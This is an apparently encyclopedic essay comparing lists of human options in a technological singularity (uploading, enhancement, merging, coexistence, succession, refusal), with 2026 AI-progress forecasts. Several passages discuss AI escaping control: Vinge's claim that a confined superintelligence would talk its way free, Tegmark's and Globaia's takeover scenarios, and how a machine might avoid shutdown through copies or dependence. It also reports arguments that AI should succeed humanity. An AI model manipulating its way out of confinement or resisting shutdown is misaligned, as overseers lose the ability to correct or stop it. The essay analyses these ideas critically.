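# Options for humans during a technological singularity: uploading, enhancement, merging with AI, coexistence and refusal

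## What a technological singularity is and what counts as an option for humans

A technological singularity is a period of very fast change that begins when greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive technical progress. Nobody knows whether such a period will come. Writers who expect one have long discussed the same few options for humans. People could become software, enhance their bodies and brains, merge with AI, live unaltered alongside it, accept it as their successor, or refuse to build it or at least delay doing so.

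### Where the idea comes from

The central argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

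Later writers often drop the proviso. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, ends his quotation of the passage just before it in *The Singularity* (2010). The proviso matters for what humans can do, because an uncooperative machine might leave them few choices of any kind. Good did not mean it as a reason to hold back, since his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

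The word "singularity" came into wide use through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that technology would soon create entities more intelligent than humans, whether through computers or by other means, and that progress would then be much faster because those entities would be driving it. He chose the word because he thought existing models of the future would fail at that point. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

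Writers often use "singularity" interchangeably with "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence". An intelligence explosion is the process Good described, in which intelligent systems build more intelligent ones, which do the same in turn. This process would produce superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The singularity is the period in which this would happen. Chalmers uses "singularity" for the explosion itself, and reserves "superintelligence" for systems at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Vinge thought that speed alone would not produce the most important kind of superintelligence. He called a mind that thinks as people do, only faster, "weakly" superhuman, and doubted that a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight, even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand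 years.

Good's conclusion depends on assumptions beyond his definition. Intelligence must be comparable between systems, as Chalmers points out, and each machine must use its ability to build the next. The gains must also not shrink too quickly. If the first machine improves on human ability by 10% and each later machine adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20% and no intelligence explosion occurs.

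### Why speed matters

People can count on carrying out an option themselves only if there is time to develop the technique and use it before superintelligent machines set the terms on which everyone lives. If the transition takes two years, a method of uploading that needs twenty years of research is not open to them. Editing the genes of embryos would also take too long, even if the technique already existed, because a child needs about twenty years to grow up.

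Chalmers notes that human enhancement might still come after the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, perhaps because the machines' designers had made them value it. The machines could then supply a technique that people had lacked the time to develop. But the option would depend on what the machines valued, so Good's proviso applies here too.

Estimates of how long a transition would last range from days to decades. Vinge, who admitted he had only analogies to rely on, talked of days or months. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from human-level AI to something more intelligent, and decades more for the step to superintelligence, though he thought years would not be an unreasonable guess.

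The shortest estimates often rest on arithmetic that Chalmers traces to the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It assumes that computers double in speed for every two years of their designers' working time, and that AI systems as able as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so speed would pass every finite level within four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, although it may permit speeds far beyond the human. The arithmetic also leaves out work that faster designers cannot speed up, such as building a chip factory.

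The most cited figures on the pace of AI today come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, growing almost fourfold each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

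The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

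The larger doubt is about the work that the tasks leave out, since the models do best where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI also seems to be progressing more slowly on everyday work inside the AI companies than METR's chart suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the companies' own data on tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

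Good's argument depends on whether AI speeds up AI development, a narrower question than how capable AI is in general. On this question, the main evidence weighing against METR's trend is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October. The company found no significant end-to-end speed-up in its AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the work and wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But a month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

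Evidence from Anthropic, a rival company, points to a faster loop. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the estimate. Largely because of this assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that in 2027 AI will become so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately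 slows the work down.

A doubling time for software tasks cannot be converted into a date for superintelligence, and the two companies' reports disagree about whether the loop has begun to speed up. But the figures make a transition of a few years a serious possibility, as well as the decades Chalmers suggests. An option that needs twenty years of groundwork will be available only if the slow estimates are right.

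### The options

Uploading means moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer, either by scanning the brain or by replacing it part by part. It relies on brain emulation, software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain does. Philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive the move.

Someone who wants greater abilities but also wants to keep a living brain could choose biological enhancement, which uses genes, cells or drugs to raise a person's abilities beyond the normal human range. "Enhancement" on its own covers any way of doing this, including electronics.

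Merging joins a living brain to AI so closely that the two work as one system. The link would be a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Typing questions to a chatbot, even constantly, does not count as merging in this sense. If a merged person gradually replaced all the living parts of their brain with electronic ones, they would have uploaded, so there is no sharp border between merging and uploading.

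Coexistence means that unaltered humans, who have neither taken enhancements nor uploaded, live in the same world as superintelligence. The term could cover legal equality, life on a reservation, or a pampered life provided by the machines.

Succession is the replacement of humans by artificial minds that people regard as their heirs. If the machines are not heirs, the replacement is human extinction, whether or not the machines caused it. Supporters of succession therefore have to explain what makes a machine an heir.

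Refusal means never building superintelligence, and delay means building it later. This option also includes capping how capable machines may become. Someone who turns down a brain implant in a world that already has superintelligence has chosen coexistence rather than refusal. Vinge believed that no law could prevent the singularity, whereas Chalmers counted both disinclination and active prevention among the things that might stop it. Delay can also serve the other options, because adding enough years to T could make a slow technique feasible.

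### Outcomes, choosers and complete lists

Lists of options tend to mix things people can do with things that may happen to them. Suppose a tenant, Mara, learns that her landlord has just sold the building. Her friends list her options as buying the flat, moving out, staying on under the new owner, or ending up on the street. She can choose to buy or move out if she has the money. Ending up on the street is an outcome, and listing it mainly makes the other entries look better. Staying on is a mixed case, because Mara can ask for a lease but only the owner can grant one. Chalmers names four "options" for humans after the singularity, including extinction, which is also an outcome. Coexistence is a mixed case, because people can decide to remain unaltered but that decision doesn't determine how the machines respond.

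Whether something is an option also depends on who is choosing. Imagine that a single clinic can safely upload 10,000 people a year. Uploading is then an option for a woman with an appointment next month but not for humanity, since eight billion people would need 800,000 years to pass through the clinic. Several governments acting together might be able to delay superintelligence, but the woman can only vote, protest or resign from a laboratory, and it may well arrive on the same day whatever she does. So even if she has good reason to keep her appointment, we can conclude very little from that about what a civilisation should do.

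Another claim is that a list is exhaustive, meaning that it leaves out no possible case. For example, on an island a few hours before a hurricane, one islander tells her neighbours that they will either board the ferry or not board it. This is true by logic alone, but it doesn't tell anyone who misses the ferry where to go. A second islander says that people must board the ferry or shelter in the church, because he has inspected every other building and none would stand. His list is complete if his inspection was sound, but a neighbour who knows of a deep cellar can prove him wrong. A third, who has not looked at the church, says that people must board the ferry or die. He may turn out to be right, but he has only assumed that nothing else is possible.

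"People will either alter themselves or stay as they are" covers every option by logic, but it isn't much help. "Merge with AI or die out" would cover every option only if an argument ruled out the others. Anyone who offers it needs a reason against each of uploading, biological enhancement, coexistence and refusal. Without those reasons, the speaker has left out options that may still be open.

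## The lists of options that writers have drawn up

Writers have been listing the possibilities since the early 1990s. Some predict what will happen, some recommend a course, and others only sort the possible cases. Few claim that their list is complete, and only two argue at any length against the options they reject.

### Vinge's routes and his best hope

In 1993 Vinge named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large network might wake up together with its users. The connection between a person and a computer might grow so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. These are routes to a singularity rather than options for humans, since computers could wake up without people changing at all. Vinge was confident that the event would happen partly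 because a failure on one route would leave the others open.

Vinge's favourite option was "intelligence amplification", his name for work on networks and interfaces that makes people more capable. He thought it was very likely a much easier route than AI alone, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans. Engineers could build on a working mind, while AI researchers would first have to find out what a mind is. Some of his proposals were modest, such as letting teams of one human and one computer enter chess tournaments. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) said that amplified researchers might be able to keep up as the runaway approached, which could leave them some control over it. So far he has been wrong about which route is easier, because AI has advanced much faster than any link between computers and living brains.

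Vinge had also hoped to show that amplification was clearly safer, but admitted he couldn't. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. In the 2005 talk he credited the same worry to a friend, Mike Gannis, who joked that if people were going to become gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the objection and suggested, as partial remedies, that governments encourage public research, because nobody can ban secret military research, and that as many people as possible share the benefits.

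This objection is a good reason not to assume that a future run by enhanced humans would be safe, but a much weaker reason to prefer machines, since a machine without human instincts may also lack human kindness.

Vinge doubted that legal bans would work, because whoever broke one would gain an advantage. He also rejected the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. A mind that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would experience almost two years in every minute of ordinary time, and Vinge had little doubt that it would eventually offer "helpful advice" that set it free. He expected built-in rules to fail as well, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals. The argument about confinement depends on people acting on advice they can't check. It is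 weaker for a machine that may only supply, say, mathematical proofs for an ordinary computer to verify, though such a machine would also be less useful.

Vinge thought people could neither prevent nor confine the machines, so he asked what the best possible singularity would be like. He answered that "humans themselves would become their own successors". Those who stayed unaltered would be treated kindly and might appear to be the masters of godlike slaves, though they would not really be in charge. He presented this as an extravagant hope and counted physical extinction among the other possibilities.

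### Several kinds of people at once

In Greg Egan's 1997 novel *Diaspora*, people have made very different choices about how to live. Yee's (2000) review, also titled *Diaspora*, describes three strands of humanity in the year 2975. "Fleshers" keep biological bodies. Some of them, the statics, stay close to the ancestral form, while others, the exuberants, have used biotechnology to change themselves, sometimes drastically. "Gleisners" live in humanoid robots. The "citizens" are software and live in communities called polises, where, according to Egan's own synopsis, "most life in the solar system now resides".

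Egan's groups stay at peace mainly by living apart. The gleisners live in space and seem to have agreed long ago to leave Earth to the fleshers. Citizens can think roughly 800 times as fast as either group, and an essay in The New Atlantis recounts that some of them scorn minds with bodies as "bacteria with spaceships". The fleshers have altered themselves in such different ways that some cannot understand each other directly, so a group called the bridgers modify their own minds to form a chain of intermediates between them. The word "enhancement" can therefore cover people who have less in common with each other than an enhanced person has with an unaltered one.

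Egan then tests the arrangement with a burst of gamma rays from two colliding neutron stars. Citizens visit Earth to warn the fleshers and urge them to upload or take shelter, but many fleshers suspect a trick. The burst destroys the minority who preferred to remain in the flesh, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Egan, Greg*, while the uploads and artificial minds survive. Since a novelist decides the outcome, the story isn't evidence about what would happen, but it does give a detailed picture of a mixed world. It also illustrates how people who stay unaltered may come to depend on warnings from minds they have no reason to trust, a drawback that the more abstract lists tend to omit.

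In *The Artilect War*, a paper with the same title as his 2005 book, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected war among three groups: Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs. "Artilect" is his word for a machine of godlike intelligence. Cosmists want to build artilects, and for some of them this is a kind of religion. Terrans oppose building them because artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

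Some Cyborgs argue that their plan would end the quarrel, because if everybody became an artilect, no one would be left to threaten. De Garis thought that the Terrans would reject it, because an advanced cyborg would look to them much like an artilect. The Terrans would also know that they could win only before the artilects became powerful, so they would strike first. The Cosmists would expect this and prepare. De Garis predicted that the resulting war, late this century, would kill billions of people.

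De Garis extrapolated his predicted death toll from those of earlier wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and their death tolls don't show what a future war would be fought over. De Garis also asked audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. The votes usually split somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40, which he took as a sign of how bitter the division would be. But he also found that most people, himself included, were highly ambivalent, and ambivalent people are unlikely to fight. The vote also offered only yes or no, so Cyborgs could not vote for their own position.

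De Garis wrote of "two (possibly three)" groups, and his hesitation is understandable. Everyone who has made up their mind is either for or against building artilects. The Cyborgs are for it, so they form a separate camp only if the question is what a person should become rather than what humanity should build.

In 2010, Chalmers published a list of four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In a talk that July, Vinge (2010) complained that enthusiasts had spent twenty years concentrating on human-centred possibilities, namely intelligence amplification, uploading and virtual reality. He said these were only part of a broad range, which also included what he called Digital Gaia, in which intelligence emerges from vast numbers of networked sensors and devices spread through the environment.

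Vinge had also changed his mind about the best historical comparison. In 1993 it was the rise of humans, a single species that came to dominate the other animals. By 2010 he thought the Cambrian explosion might be closer. About half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex life appeared over some millions of years, and Vinge thought the coming era could bring as much variety in decades. This changes what a list of options should look like, because uploads, enhanced people and unaltered people could all exist together, instead of one kind of mind taking over. Vinge left open whether the first minds to arrive would block the rest.

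He also argued that ordinary humans would be useful in such a world as "the all-purpose backup", because disasters can happen to any being. In Egan's novel, hardened machines are the backup, surviving radiation that kills living bodies. An event that destroyed electronics might spare living bodies instead. Both cases are reasons for a civilisation to include more than one kind of mind, although a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily choose to maintain a backup.

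### Ruling out the alternatives

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce expected biological humanity to enter a symbiosis with AI and then transform itself. His *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020) calls this future "co-evolution" and compares it with two others. In co-evolution, which Pearce favours, people use AI to edit their genes and improve their minds, and the improved people develop better AI and better editing tools. "Fusion" covers brain implants and uploading, as in the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. "Replacement" means that software improves itself until humans become irrelevant. Pearce counts de Garis's war as a violent form of replacement and describes it as a war of artilects against humans, but in de Garis's own account, human camps fight over whether to build artilects.

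Pearce rejects full fusion and replacement because of his views on consciousness. Different parts of the brain process a ball's colour, shape and movement, yet a person sees a single ball. Explaining how this happens is known as the binding problem. Pearce conjectures that the brain does it through extremely brief quantum states, which ordinary digital computers do not use in this way. If so, no program running on such a computer could have a unified mind, and uploading a person would fail. Full superintelligence, as he defines it, includes mastery of conscious experience, so an unconscious machine could never reach it.

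Few other writers who list options go as far as Pearce in arguing against the alternatives, but his argument depends on a theory that most AI researchers reject. He says that until someone can test the conjecture, it is little more than "philosophical hand-waving". Critics object that quantum states in a warm brain break down almost instantly. Pearce replies that the brain might use states that brief.

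Even if Pearce is right about consciousness, machines that feel nothing could still replace people in doing research, winning contracts and commanding weapons. Pearce answers that people could switch such a machine off, because to stop them it would have to watch them everywhere and predict their actions in real time, which he considers computationally intractable. But the machine might stay on without predicting everyone, if copies ran in many places or if people depended on it so heavily that nobody wanted to turn it off.

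Pearce also concedes that genetic self-improvement, his favourite of the three scenarios, seems too slow to compete with machines, and he relies on AI to speed it up. He does not consider delaying AI as a fourth scenario, even though his favourite needs time.

### Longer lists

In *Superintelligence survey*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) invited the public to consider what kind of future they want, not only what will happen. The survey accompanied his book *Life 3.0*, which describes twelve scenarios. The survey page reports the answers of the first 14,866 participants, who chose to take part, so the results can't be taken to represent public opinion.

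*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve scenarios in a sentence or two each. They are easier to understand when grouped by whether superintelligence exists, who controls it and what happens to humans.

Superintelligence exists in eight of the scenarios. Humans control it only in "enslaved god", where they confine it and use it to produce technology and wealth. Vinge's doubts about confinement apply directly here. In "libertarian utopia" nobody rules everyone, and property rights keep the peace between humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences. AI has the upper hand in the other six. It may run society openly as a "benevolent dictator", look after people in secret as a "protector god", or keep some of them like zoo animals as a "zookeeper". A "gatekeeper" interferes only to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. Humans disappear in the last two scenarios.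 In one, "conquerors" kill them, and in the other, they give way gracefully to "descendants" they regard as worthy heirs.

In the four scenarios without superintelligence, humanity destroys itself by other means, returns to a pre-technological life, lives under a surveillance state that bans superintelligence research, or creates an "egalitarian utopia". That utopia abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income, which removes the incentive to build superintelligence, according to the consultancy Innovation Vista's summary of the book.

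Humans survive in nine of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, but that share is not a probability of survival, because he could have added or merged scenarios without changing the actual odds. Superintelligence is either built or not, so those two categories cover every case. The scenarios within each are only examples, and the selection affects how the options look. The two in which people deliberately stop the technology require either an Orwellian state or a way of life like that of the Amish. The list omits milder forms of refusal, such as a treaty that limits only the most powerful AI systems or delays them for thirty years.

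Catriona Campbell's *AI by Design* describes five futures and illustrates them with speculative fiction. People could carry on as before, live in a simulation after AI has taken over, leave for Mars, join a new Luddite resistance, or merge with AI. Campbell prefers merging, and her example is an early adopter called Peter the Human Cyborg. Living in a simulation is an outcome, but people could at least try the other four. Leaving for Mars, which most lists omit, amounts to coexistence at a distance, because it would protect the travellers only if superintelligence had no wish to follow them.

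More recent lists are longer or more systematic. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive map with data from 2026, plots 26 ways for humans and AI to coexist and 8 routes to an AI takeover. One axis shows how much control humans keep, and the other shows how well they fare. Many lists don't separate the two, but people could live comfortably with no say in anything, or keep control and use it badly. Globaia notes that most of the scenarios involve surrendering control, but as with Tegmark's twelve, this count depends on how the author divided up the cases. Small distinctions can easily increase the number. For example, the online list *60+ Possible Futures* has two entries in which an AI kills everyone and turns their atoms into paperclips, and they differ only in whether the AI is conscious.

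Planners can use a list even if it is incomplete. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios, from a slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, as varied starting points for testing policies. Testing a policy against all five can reveal weaknesses, but it can't show that the policy would work in a scenario that isn't on the list.

A good argument can also shorten a list of options. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the view that superintelligence outside human control would be incompatible with human life. Believers in this doctrine don't claim to know exactly how events would unfold. If they are right, as many as five of Tegmark's scenarios are impossible, namely those in which humans live on beside a superintelligence they don't control.

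More scenarios have not given people a clearer idea of what to aim for. The computer scientist David Duvenaud helped convene a July 2025 workshop on civilisation after AI reaches human level. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he hoped the workshop would make people realise that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there", but worried that it would instead make experts seem to be calmly handling the situation.

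### The lists compared

| List | Options named | Purpose | Who chooses | Reason for completeness | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Humans become their own successors; unaltered people live on; extinction | Predicts a singularity and hopes for the first two | Those who set the starting conditions | Argues that bans and confinement would fail, but not that the list is complete | Delay; uploading as a separate option |
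| Egan, *Diaspora* | Unaltered bodies, altered bodies, robots, software citizens | Imagines a mixed world | Individuals and communities | None; it is fiction | One superintelligence with power over everyone |
| De Garis | Build artilects, oppose them, become them | Predicts a war | Political camps | "For or against" covers everyone who has decided | People who decline implants but let others have them |
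| Pearce | Co-evolution, fusion, replacement | Predicts and favours co-evolution | People who edit their own genes | Argues against fusion and replacement from a theory of consciousness | Refusal, delay, lasting coexistence with unaltered humans |
| Tegmark | Twelve scenarios, with and without superintelligence | Classifies, and asks what readers want | Humanity, until an AI takes charge | Only "built or not built" is complete | Delay; a limited ban by treaty |
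| Campbell | Carry on, live in a simulation, leave for Mars, resist, merge | Predicts, and recommends merging | Mostly individuals and groups | None claimed | Uploading; biological enhancement |
| Globaia | 26 forms of coexistence and 8 takeover routes | Classifies by control and wellbeing | Varies by scenario | The axes cover every degree of both; the scenarios are examples | Differences between groups in the same world |

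One way to test the lists is to apply them all to the same hypothetical world, in which one billion people have uploaded, two billion have implants that join their brains to AI, and five billion have refused both. Superintelligent machines exist in this world, and everyone lives in peace.

Tegmark's libertarian utopia fits this world almost exactly. Without machines or property ownership, this world would be his egalitarian utopia. Vinge's best hope also fits, with the uploaded and the implanted as humanity's successors, who treat the other five billion people kindly. His four routes to superhuman intelligence do not fit, because refusing is not a route to it. Egan calls the uploads citizens and those who refused statics. He has no separate name for people with implants, but they would count as fleshers as long as they kept their living bodies.

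Globaia's map can show the world only as a single point. If uploads helped to govern the world while those who refused were comfortable but had no vote, a point halfway along the control axis would describe neither group.

This world doesn't fit de Garis's list. The people with implants are Cyborgs, but the uploads have no camp. The five billion who refused are Terrans only if they also want to stop everyone else, and in that case de Garis would expect a war long before the world settled into this state. Campbell's list has merging for the people with implants and carrying on for those who refused, but nothing for the uploads. Pearce's "fusion" describes three billion people but not the other five billion, who have been neither replaced nor improved.

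Egan sorts people, while Pearce sorts futures for humanity as a whole. A list of futures can include a divided world only if one of its entries is a mixture, as two of Tegmark's are. "Humanity will merge with AI or die out" has no such entry. In the imagined world, six billion of the eight billion people have not merged with AI, and humanity has not died out.

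## Chalmers's argument that humans should become superintelligent themselves

Chalmers's 2010 paper lists four options for humans and argues, in a few paragraphs, that the one he called integration is better than the other three. The numbered steps below give his argument.

1. In a world with machines more intelligent than any human, the place of humans will be extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration.
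2. Extinction is undesirable from a self-interested point of view.
3. Isolation, in which humans have little or no contact with the machines, would be unattractive to many people, because they would be shutting themselves off from progress elsewhere.
4. Inferiority, in which humans share a world with the machines as lesser beings, may be unworkable because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster. It also threatens to make human lives much less significant.
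5. Integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves, is therefore preferable.
6. To match the machines' speed and capacity in the long run, humans will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely.
7. In the long run, then, integration means uploading followed by enhancement.

Chalmers's argument ranks integration above extinction, isolation and inferiority. Good reasons for disliking those three outcomes don't rule them out, so they don't show that integration will be available.

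By Chalmers's estimates, people might have to wait a long time to upload. In 2010 he thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would exist before 2100. In his 2012 reply to critics, he allowed until the end of this century for scientists to simulate individual brain cells very well, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He chose cautious figures because he only wanted to show that emulation is possible within centuries. But if they are right, people could live beside superintelligent machines for a century or more before anyone could upload. He also thought that AI research not based on the human brain might well succeed first, and that trying to deter it was probably unrealistic.

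Chalmers's reply answered 26 commentaries on the paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, about twelve of which deal mainly with whether a singularity, or human-level AI, will happen at all. Chalmers does not return to the list of four in his reply, and neither he nor the symposium's editor, in *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), mentions a commentary that attacks it. But several commentators gave reasons to doubt particular steps of his argument.

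### Whether the four options cover every case

Chalmers doesn't explain why there should be exactly four options, but three yes-or-no questions will generate them.

| Do humans exist? | Do they interact with the machines? | Are they the machines' equals? | Option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Extinction |
| Yes | No | – | Isolation |
| Yes | Yes | No | Inferiority |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Integration |

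If everyone shares the same fate, any world with such machines must fit one of these rows. But the names of the rows don't follow from the answers. Humans and machines could be unequal because humans are in charge, as in Tegmark's "enslaved god", which would be odd to call inferiority. They could also be equals because people had limited the machines instead of enhancing themselves. Even the answer to whether humans exist depends on one's view of uploading, because anyone who thinks it kills a person would regard a world of uploads as extinction.

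Earlier in the paper, Chalmers suggested that developers might begin with limited machines, such as AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own. They could also test early systems in virtual worlds and slow down any they came to distrust. He thought that limits on what AI can do would be unstable in the long run, because somebody would eventually create AI with abilities like ours, if only by emulating a brain, and then enhance it. This instability is a reason to leave limited machines off a list of permanent arrangements, but a weaker reason to leave them off a list of options altogether, since a limit that lasted a hundred years would cover the lives of nearly everyone now alive.

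Chalmers also asks what "our" place will be, as if everyone will have the same one. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter says he essentially agrees with Chalmers but describes two groups with very different fates. "Insiders" take part in the singularity as software, while "outsiders" keep their biological brains and watch. In the imagined world of eight billion people, the uploads would be insiders and the five billion who refused to change would be outsiders.

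Applying the three questions to each person separately seems to repair this gap, but then humanity can no longer use the ranking to decide what to prefer. Even if integration is better than inferiority for one person, integration for one billion people and inferiority for the rest is not necessarily better than inferiority for everyone. People who share the worry of one of Vinge's reviewers about an enhanced elite might prefer that nobody integrates.

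People could also pass through several of the options in turn. Chalmers ends his paper by recommending gradual uploading for those still alive when it becomes possible and reconstruction from records for those who have died, so a person could die and later achieve integration. He jokes that his own strategy is to write about the singularity in the hope that his successors will reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

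The order matters because people who live apart from the machines for fifty years can still upload afterwards, if the machines allow it, whereas uploading with a scanner that destroys the brain cannot be reversed. Someone who agrees with Chalmers that integration is better than permanent isolation could therefore choose isolation until others have uploaded and survived.

Finally, superintelligence might never exist. Chalmers asks only what follows "if we create" a world with such machines, so his list doesn't need to include this case. But readers who use the list to decide what to do now would overlook it. The historian Michael Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, first asks whether superintelligent machines are possible and whether humans will build them, and argues that humans should not. He then asks whether one machine will dominate the world and, if none does, how humans will relate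 to the machines.

In the symposium, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) proposed a middle course between building superintelligence and refusing to build it. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* describes a mildly superhuman system with powers of surveillance, which would prevent a singularity forever or delay it until people understood how to bring one about safely. In an earlier, popular version of the proposal, Goertzel wrote that this would give humanity time to work out what kind of singularity it wants. People living under such a system would be somewhat inferior to it, but they would have chosen the arrangement, perhaps as a step towards integration.

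Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but doubted that the nanny would be built in time. A nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, a more intelligent system without its restrictions would probably exist. A huge worldwide project might avoid this problem, but a single rogue group could still ruin it.

### The case for succession

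Chalmers says that extinction is obviously undesirable from a self-interested standpoint. This is true of a sudden catastrophe, but less obvious if extinction is slow. If people had fewer and fewer children over two centuries while machines took over their work, humanity could die out without anyone dying early. People who object to that outcome must care about something beyond themselves and the people they know.

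Supporters of succession believe that machines could carry on what matters most. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent robots as the children of human minds, who would work for people for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while humanity faded away like an aged parent.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning, has argued in talks and interviews since 2023 that people should prepare for AI to succeed humans rather than resist it. He reasons that nobody can decide on behalf of all humanity, that researchers will discover how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. If he is right, succession is likely, but he needs a separate argument to show that it would be good.

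The disagreement reportedly helped end the friendship between Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to a *Business Insider* report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Page called Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk answered that he was indeed pro-human. Effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, wrote on a website that they had "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

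Chalmers distinguishes what is good for a particular person, and for those the person cares about, from what is good from a neutral standpoint. He writes that replacing humans with machines would plausibly be bad in the personal sense but might be objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He thinks a moral comparison between enhancing humans and creating a better species could go either way. His preference for integration therefore depends on taking the personal standpoint, and a supporter of succession can accept his ranking as a guide to self-interest while rejecting it as a guide to what humanity should do.

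The principle about intelligence and complexity has consequences most people reject, such as that a brilliant adult's life matters more than a small child's. Even if it is true, it is a reason to create machines, not to let humans disappear. If a trillion superintelligent minds were flourishing among the asteroids, eight billion humans on Earth would still add to the total value, unless the machines could do more with the resources those humans used. A supporter of succession therefore has to show either that humans and machines can't both flourish, or that humans should give up their resources for the greater good.

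Astral Codex Ten suggests that machines worthy of succeeding humans should be conscious, distinct individuals that care about things like art, philosophy and science for their own sake. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics because it helps with making paperclips, but it might have no use for music. On this view, a civilisation of curious, playful robots that remembered humans fondly could be an acceptable successor, while a swarm of unconscious paperclip-makers would be a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten expects the default outcome to lie somewhere between the two.

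Even a worthy successor may have no right to take over. In the essay's main thought experiment, scientists detect a fleet of advanced aliens on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, but almost everyone would want humanity to defend itself. The author compares humanity to Native Americans who did not want English colonists to wipe them out, and concludes that rights to life, liberty and property are enough to justify the defence. This is a good objection to succession by force, but not to slow, voluntary succession, in which nobody attacks anyone.

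Humanity's heirs may be unfamiliar even if they are biological. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, the economist Robin Hanson argued that their worries about AI depend little on how artificial our descendants are. The people of the year 3000 may have values that people today would find repugnant, even if nobody builds a superintelligent machine. But the comparison has limits, because human children inherit bodies and emotions much like their parents', and a generation usually has decades to influence the next one before handing over power.

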